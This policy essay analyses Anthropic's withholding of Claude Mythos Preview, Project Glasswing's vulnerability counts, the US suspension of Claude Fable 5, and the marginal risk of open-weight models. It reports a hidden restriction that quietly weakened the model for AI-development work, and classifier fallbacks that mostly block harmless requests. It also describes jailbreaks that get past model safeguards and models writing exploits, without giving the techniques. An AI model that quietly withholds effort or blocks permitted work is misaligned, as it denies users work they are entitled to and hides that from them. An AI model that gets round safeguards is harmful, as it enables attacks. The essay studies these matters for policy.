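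The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks, by which the policy means existential threats or the collapse of global systems, remained low. It gave up the benefits of release to prevent harm that was smaller but much more likely. It still couldn't be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, and it again applied classifiers. Dangerous capabilities had also become harder to rule out, because Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of the most objective tests, which left Anthropic relying more on judgement.

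OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 in 2019 on a general precautionary principle, and the model turned out to be harmless. thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had a much firmer basis for its decision, because releasing Mythos would have let anyone with a credit card obtain attacks on nearly all the world's important software. "Nearly all" may be too strong, given the British institute's results on hardened networks. But unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could point to working exploits.

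Anthropic had shown what the model could do, but it still had to forecast how much damage people would do with it. The forecast had four steps: important software contains many unpatched flaws, the model would let people with little skill exploit them, the company had no safeguard that could reliably prevent this, and fixes would arrive too slowly once the damage began.

A rough calculation shows how much damage would justify withholding the model. Anthropic guessed in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its plan for the model, that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year. The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and cybercrime would cost about $86 billion over that period at that rate. If an unprotected release had raised it by 1 percent, the extra damage would have been about $0.9 billion. Someone who values nine weeks of general use at $3 billion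 should therefore favour withholding the model if they expect an increase of more than about 3.5 percent. Anthropic estimated neither the increase nor the lost benefit in its announcement.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, soon cited the model as evidence for new laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that Anthropic had supported only transparency laws such as SB 53 while it was unclear what form the risks would take. He argues that Mythos Preview made the risks clear enough to justify compulsory outside testing and a government power to block releases. Newsom had asked for roughly this kind of evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. Amodei also had a commercial reason to want such a law, because it would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

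### Project Glasswing and the head start

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

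Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

Anthropic expected attackers to get a model of similar ability soon, whatever it did, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. Once a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it and report it to the software's maintainers, who then write a patch. Users have to install the patch quickly, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn a public notice of a flaw into a working exploit without human help. A head start therefore has to last long enough for the slowest of these steps.

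They expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. Fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes, are now a standard defence, though people worried at first that attackers would benefit most from them. But they wrote that attackers could have the advantage in the short run if developers released such models carelessly.

### Who lost what

Ordinary users went without a considerably better general-purpose model. WaveSpeedAI, citing the system card, lists 93.9 percent for Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, against 80.8 percent for Opus 4.6. On problems from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 97.6 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3 percent. The loss shrank as Anthropic released better public models. *Behold Mythos!*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported that by June, Claude Fable 5, the first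 model of Mythos Preview's class on general sale, was only four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

Some customers can lose far more than the average. In early testing of Fable 5, the payments company Stripe reported that the model finished a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. This is a selected success with a slightly later model, but it suggests what some firms could have done with Mythos Preview in April.

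Small firms outside the programme could not buy access, and had to defend themselves with weaker tools than Google or JPMorganChase had. Those that used Linux or Firefox still benefited, along with all other users, when a partner fixed flaws in that software. Partners were also restricted to using the model for cybersecurity, which kept them from using it to build products ahead of smaller competitors.

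Researchers outside the programme lost the chance to test Anthropic's claims, and scientists lost a research tool. Anthropic's protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the wait was a reasonable trade for giving defenders extra time, and wrote "I can live with that" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

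Anthropic lost sales, though it did not say how much. The $100 million in credits probably cost it less than $100 million, since credits are computing time valued at the price customers pay. The decision also brought Anthropic publicity. Willison remarked that calling your own model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he still thought the caution was justified.

An April release of Mythos Preview would not have reached everyone, so some of the benefits that users seemed to lose were never available to them. At $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, the model cost two and a half times as much as Fable 5 did in June. Even in June, Anthropic expected more demand for Fable 5 than it could serve, and planned to remove it from its subscription plans after two weeks.

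### What Epoch AI found

Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The gain in finding flaws was much less certain. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But these organisations had also begun to spend far more on looking, partly with Anthropic's credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview produced five reports for them, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability.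 Epoch AI thought the model's main advantage for defenders was that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified the flaws that mattered.

This pattern supports withholding the model more than it supports the claims for Glasswing. The largest improvement was in exploits, which attackers need most. Defenders outside the programme could still search for flaws with the models they had, as Carlini and colleagues advised, so they lost less from the restriction than the headlines suggested. It also follows that some of Glasswing's results came from the money and attention, which Anthropic could have supplied with a public model.

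### How many flaws were fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, the company wrote in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Patching went worse for open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 had been patched. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

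Anthropic publishes a running count on a dashboard, along with a ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May count, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November count. The security firm VulnCheck separately counted the ledger entries and found 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

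| Count | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard, 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6 percent |
| Dashboard, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12 percent |
| VulnCheck's count of the ledger, 2 November | 5,083 | 217 | 4 percent |

The two November counts show the same number of flaws reported by Anthropic but different numbers with a fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had found a similar mismatch in the summer's figures and suspected careless record-keeping. Perhaps the dashboard counts every patch Anthropic knows of, while the ledger identifies a flaw only once its disclosure period ends. Either way, most of the reported flaws still had no known fix after seven months.

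These counts leave out much of what Glasswing did. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without entering them in Anthropic's ledger. Some of the other criticisms in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) are harder to answer. Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of findings as high or critical, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, and by November Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates.

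Progress was limited by how fast people could review and fix flaws. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. Meanwhile, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, because they could change their own code without waiting for a volunteer.

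With 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 still open, the low number of fixes can support either side of the debate over Anthropic's decision. If few flaws get fixed, the head start achieved less, so there was less reason to make everyone else wait. But an attacker with an unprotected model could have used any flaw that was still open, so releasing the model would have done more damage.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

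On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a Mythos-level model. It released one 18 days later, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had reversed its position.

In June Anthropic launched one model under two names: Claude Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity safeguards and was for Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, which was for everyone. Fable 5 had new classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they detected one, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. The US government later had the model suspended temporarily.

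This arrangement restored most of the benefits given up in the April decision. Anthropic had withheld all of Mythos Preview's abilities, including mathematics and ordinary programming, because of its hacking skills. Classifiers allowed the company to keep those skills restricted and sell the rest. Most uses were therefore delayed by nine weeks, and some by much longer.

Anthropic had said in April that it would release such models once it had adequate safeguards, so it had the burden of showing that its safeguards were adequate. Its main evidence was that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any request, and had found none. But finding none in 1,000 hours is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours, and attackers around the world can easily spend more time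 than that. The British institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Anthropic said that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

### The cost of wrongly blocked requests

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered a fallback to the weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure doesn't show how many of the affected requests were harmless, but most probably were. If, for example, 4 percent of sessions triggered a fallback and one session in 1,000 was malicious, at least 97.5 percent of the affected sessions would be benign, even if the classifiers caught every malicious session.

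Some of these blocks were classifier errors, and others were deliberate. Anthropic chose broad safeguards, accepting more false alarms, so that it could release the model sooner. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose. A user with one blocked question loses little, because Opus 4.8 usually gives a decent answer.

The safeguards mostly affect people in a few professions. In its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic tells security workers to expect high fallback rates and does not recommend the model for professional biology research or drug development. A drug designer may therefore get almost none of the improvement, while most programmers get nearly all of it. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic charges for blocked biology requests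 even when the model produces no answer, to discourage organised attacks on the safeguards. It said that false alarms were rarest in the categories where it charges, but did not give the rate.

The loudest complaints concerned restrictions that users could not see. According to drkpxl's personal blog, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic at first quietly made the model less useful for some work on building advanced AI. Researchers protested when they found this in the system card, and the company switched to a visible fallback. A hidden restriction is worse than a visible one of the same strength, because a researcher may mistake a poor answer for the model's best and never try another tool.

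Business customers also lost some confidentiality, because Anthropic now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks. It has made some safeguards less burdensome by updating the biology classifier in August and opening a larger programme in October, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks.

### Too long or too short

The clearest sign that the wait was too short would be a series of break-ins through flaws that Anthropic had reported before 9 June and maintainers had not yet patched. Another would be a universal jailbreak in wide use. By the software industry's convention, maintainers get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. A flaw reported on 7 April could thus have stayed open until 6 July, four weeks after Fable 5 came out, and during those weeks the classifiers had to stop attackers from using the model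 to exploit it.

VulnCheck has counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The second figure is mildly reassuring, but it covers only attacks that somebody noticed and doesn't show whether the attackers had help from a Claude model.

The wait would seem too long if Anthropic already had classifiers in April that were nearly as good as the ones it launched in June. It would also seem too long if a rival released an equally skilled model without such safeguards and attacks did not rise, which would suggest that Anthropic had overestimated the danger. The lack of a rise in attacks that spring would not by itself show that the wait was too long, because it would be expected whether withholding the model worked or was unnecessary.

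The remaining restrictions are easier to judge. Anthropic could take a random sample of blocked requests, ask outside biologists and security experts how many were harmless, and publish that share along with how much worse the fallback answers were. It already keeps the traffic for 30 days, partly to find false alarms.

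## The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, relying largely on its own judgement that the model's safeguards were good enough. Three days later the US government forced the model offline. According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), this was apparently the first time the government had forced a commercial AI product offline. Officials published no evidence for the order and set no end date.

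### From launch to return

A week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to S&P Global (2026), the order directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had notified officials of its plans for Fable 5 several times and they hadn't objected.

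Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

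On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for Project Glasswing partners. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign users in America and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company couldn't reliably check anyone's nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

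On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In exchange, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it saw, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models. Fable 5 began returning to customers on 1 July, after about 18 days of suspension.

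### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same night. The company wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

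On 30 June, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact missing from its first statement. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

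Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She does not work for Anthropic, but Anthropic chose to show her the report.

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. In it, he cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied his restrictions to foreign nationals of every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

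### The government's account

The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that officials asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP.

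In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because Anthropic plainly thought the finding was trivial, and officials may have taken an argument about its seriousness as a refusal.

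Officials also claimed to know more than the Amazon report showed. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the NSA said that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Administration officials told FOX Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, but Anthropic denies this. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear.

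The two sides had also disagreed about who could use Mythos. The government had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a source close to the company, but the episode damaged trust. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

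That dispute would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Vetted partners already had Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, so they would gain little from a way around Fable 5's. But if officials no longer trusted Anthropic to choose its partners, they had a reason to restrict both models.

### Disproportionate or unexplained

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its comparison tests are evidence for this, because if Haiku 4.5 can do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, an attacker gains almost nothing from those particular answers.

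But the tests cover only the answers in Amazon's report, and officials were worried about what else the same method might unlock. Finding out would require trying the jailbreak on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its June account includes no results from such a trial, and the government hasn't published any either. The NSA's reported conclusion doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic itself had said that jailbreaks would be found, and the important issue is how much each one unlocks.

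Anthropic's complaint about the missing details is not evidence about the size of the risk, because officials could have sent the same letter with excellent intelligence or with none. On the public evidence, the jailbreak that Amazon reported probably added little danger, but nobody outside the government can judge whatever else officials may have known.

Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. That would be true if any narrow jailbreak were enough to block a model's release, since no developer can prevent them all. But officials told Axios that they were concerned only with models at the level of Mythos or above, so weaker models could still have been released. For models at that level, Anthropic's warning is correct, because officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody can bypass, and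 a developer held to that standard can't release the model at all.

Anthropic reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers had a view fairly close to the company's. But even safeguards that strong could be too weak for a model this capable.

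### The case for acting first

The best defence of the order holds even if the jailbreak wasn't serious. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative move, because the government can stop the possible leak first and argue about the technical merits later.

The timing strengthens this argument, because after three days few customers had built their work around Fable 5, and customers could return to the models they had used the week before. Misuse would have been harder to reverse than the suspension, which the government could lift in a day, because attackers keep any exploit they have already copied. Many of the flaws that Anthropic had found in open-source software were still unpatched that month, so even a short period of misuse could have done lasting damage. Officials also had a good reason to keep some evidence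 from the public, since publishing a working jailbreak teaches people how to use it.

The argument weakens as the suspension goes on. Suppose that Fable 5 is worth $50 million a day more to its users than the older models, and that a serious jailbreak would lead to $5 billion of damage if the model stayed online. An 18-day suspension costs $900 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the jailbreak is serious is above 18 percent. Now suppose that a reliable check takes three days, and the model stays offline for the other 15 only if the check finds a serious problem. This plan is worthwhile if the chance is above about 3.5 percent. A suspicion strong enough to justify three days offline may therefore be far too weak to justify 18.

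Officials can keep information from the public and still share it with the developer. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so officials protected nothing by withholding their interpretation of Amazon's report from the company, and they made the jailbreak harder to fix. There could be a reason to withhold intelligence about a Chinese group if sharing it would expose a source.

When the government doesn't disclose its evidence, it is also hard for outsiders to tell whether its stated reason is a pretext. Anthropic was suing the government because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. A White House official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated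 to the controls. Outsiders had no way to check whether this was true.

The order was also rather poorly suited to the threat. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. Rozenshtein, a law professor, adds that a control on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Costs and missing checks

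Every Fable 5 customer lost the model for 18 days, and at least one, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also slowed some defensive work by taking Mythos 5 from Glasswing partners for two weeks. Partners outside the approved list waited longer, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for American and foreign partners.

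Some of the disruption to users continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that other models can do the same things, its users face these extra interruptions for almost no gain in safety, but if the officials were right, the classifier is the main benefit of the order.

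Other developers had to consider whether the government might suspend their models too. One person familiar with the matter called the arrangement "a de-facto licensing regime" to Axios. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme.

Critics objected that nobody had properly tested the danger first. Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), wrote that the directive was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences, but they don't have to approve a letter like Lutnick's.

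The NSA reportedly reviewed the jailbreak, so at least one technical agency seems to have taken part. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer did not make clear whether CAISI had tested this jailbreak before the letter went out.

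Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". The Harvard Law Review essay gives one reason for doubt, which is that a person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model itself, so it's hard to call this an export.

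### What a reasoned order would contain

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what facts and technical tests the order was based on, whether other public models had the same ability, and who would decide to lift the restriction, by what criteria and when. A good order would have answered most of these questions itself. It should also address what the suspension would cost, which the representatives didn't ask.

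Lutnick could have named the kind of attacker and the kind of attack in a sentence or two, and put the details in a classified annex for Congress and Anthropic's cleared staff. The four members offered to attend a classified briefing, so secrecy did not prevent him from telling them.

The case for the order also needed an estimate of the marginal risk, comparing the jailbroken Fable 5 with models that stayed on sale. Since June, Anthropic has been drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily people can obtain the method. A shared scale would help, but a government should test one written by the companies it regulates before adopting it.

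On the other side of the comparison, the order would list who loses access and what they can use instead. Lutnick might have seen from that list that he was taking a defensive tool from Glasswing partners, and he could have exempted them on the first day instead of the fourteenth.

The restriction ran "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), so the model stayed off until Anthropic could change officials' minds. An order that expired after seven days unless the department renewed it would have let officials act on suspicion at first, then put the burden on them each week to produce test results. Tech Policy Press observes that even the letter easing the controls did little to answer the deeper questions.

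Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the restriction. A real appeal would go to a judge or an official outside that department who could see the secret evidence and decide within days. Shortly before the order, Amodei had called for a government power to block releases, along with protections against political favouritism.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

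Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves held back evidence of a danger, with the government's agreement. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the companies said that while testing unreleased models they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies named no algorithms and won't publish their methods.

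The public again had to take a danger on trust, but this time Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, had checked it. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The companies also advised people to switch to the newer standards, and moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027.

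Withholding the methods deprives other cryptographers of some knowledge, but stopping the research would be a greater loss. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

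The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She favours careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The joint statement partly supports her view, because two companies had separately found weaknesses within months. If others will soon find them too, a pause mainly leaves defenders with less time. The officials' fear is more persuasive if foreign rivals are far behind and theft is their quickest way to catch up.

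How much defenders would lose from a pause also depends on what it covers. They already know they should replace the older algorithms, so they would lose little if researchers stopped looking for better attacks on those. They would lose much more if the pause extended to the replacements. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, before any production system depended on it.

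## Open-weight models and the risk that withholding removes

The US government could take Claude Fable 5 offline in an evening because the model ran on Anthropic's computers. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Publishing weights also spreads benefits more widely than any other kind of release, so wrongly publishing or wrongly withholding them can have serious consequences.

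### What only open weights provide

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 assessment by the British AI Security Institute, lists the main benefits of open-weight models. Users can run these models on their own machines, so a hospital can keep its records on site. They can also adapt a model to a narrow task and pay only for computing. The developer can't change or retire the version they rely on, and some safety research is possible only with access to the weights.

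*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The company's responders wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The responders finished the work on their own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

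Many of a model's other benefits don't depend on publishing the weights. Moonshot, another Chinese company, let people use its model Kimi K3 online for eleven days before it published the weights. A developer that offers a hosted version and withholds only the weights therefore gives up much less than Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview altogether. The developer also keeps the option to publish the weights later.

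Once a model's weights are published, the developer loses most of its means of preventing misuse. It can't monitor users, screen their requests or ban them. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others have found much the same. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

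### Marginal risk

People could do some of this harm with existing tools or rival systems, so the relevant risk is the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open weights.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out their six steps. Here they are applied to the risk that criminals will use GLM-5.3 to attack web browsers:

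1. Specify the threat. A criminal group uses the model to write exploits against people whose browsers are out of date.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Criminals can already write exploits, buy them, or try to get past the safeguards on a closed model.
3. Describe the existing defences. Browser makers fix flaws and send out updates automatically.
4. Give evidence of what the release adds. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.
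5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the addition. In this case Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The $1,000 may leave out skilled labour, for example, and some criminals may lack the hardware to run the model.

How much danger an open-weight model adds depends on what it is compared with. GLM-5.3 adds a great deal to what a criminal could do with a search engine. It adds less to what a criminal could do with closed models of similar skill, and that addition comes mainly from its lack of effective safeguards. Compared with GLM-5.2, it adds only a few months of progress. The benefits need to be compared in the same way. A new open-weight model that is slightly worse than one people can already download adds little danger, but it also adds little benefit except to users who can't or won't use the existing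 one.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to show how large the marginal risk was. They also found that researchers disagreed partly because they studied different steps in assessing risk. For instance, researchers may show that a model gives dangerous instructions without checking whether a web search would turn up the same ones. Because the marginal risk was unknown, the default applied, which in 2024 was that anyone could publish weights.

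### The NTIA's decision and what followed

President Biden had asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) whether to change that default. In July 2024, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered three approaches: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models and preparing to respond, or accepting or promoting openness. The agency recommended that the government not restrict weights for now, but collect and evaluate evidence and keep the option of restricting later models.

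The NTIA relied on marginal risk but didn't claim to have measured it. The agency conceded in its report, quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult." It thus put the burden of evidence on anyone who wanted a restriction and told the government to look for that evidence. This is more careful than simply waiting, but the agency kept open the option of restriction only for future models.

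President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July supported open-weight models. The government kept testing them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September 2026.

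In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary testing of models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would leave out open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reported that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, and that open-weight models may need review later if they become much more capable. The government still hadn't published the plan in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the plan covered.

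The exemption is odd if irreversibility matters, because the government would test models that a developer can withdraw but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. A partial defence is that the best American open-weight model is weaker than a Chinese one that anyone can download, so the marginal risk of releasing it is probably small. But a single new release could change that, and a voluntary test beforehand would be a very small burden.

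American rules also have limited reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls on chips may slow the training of a future Chinese model, but Commey points out that they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. An American ban on open weights would leave Kimi and GLM available.

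### Who a restriction delays

Commey starts by observing that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. The paper distinguishes three groups outside the developer. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, copy a hosted model's abilities or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is cheap and easy to get. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many of them short of money.

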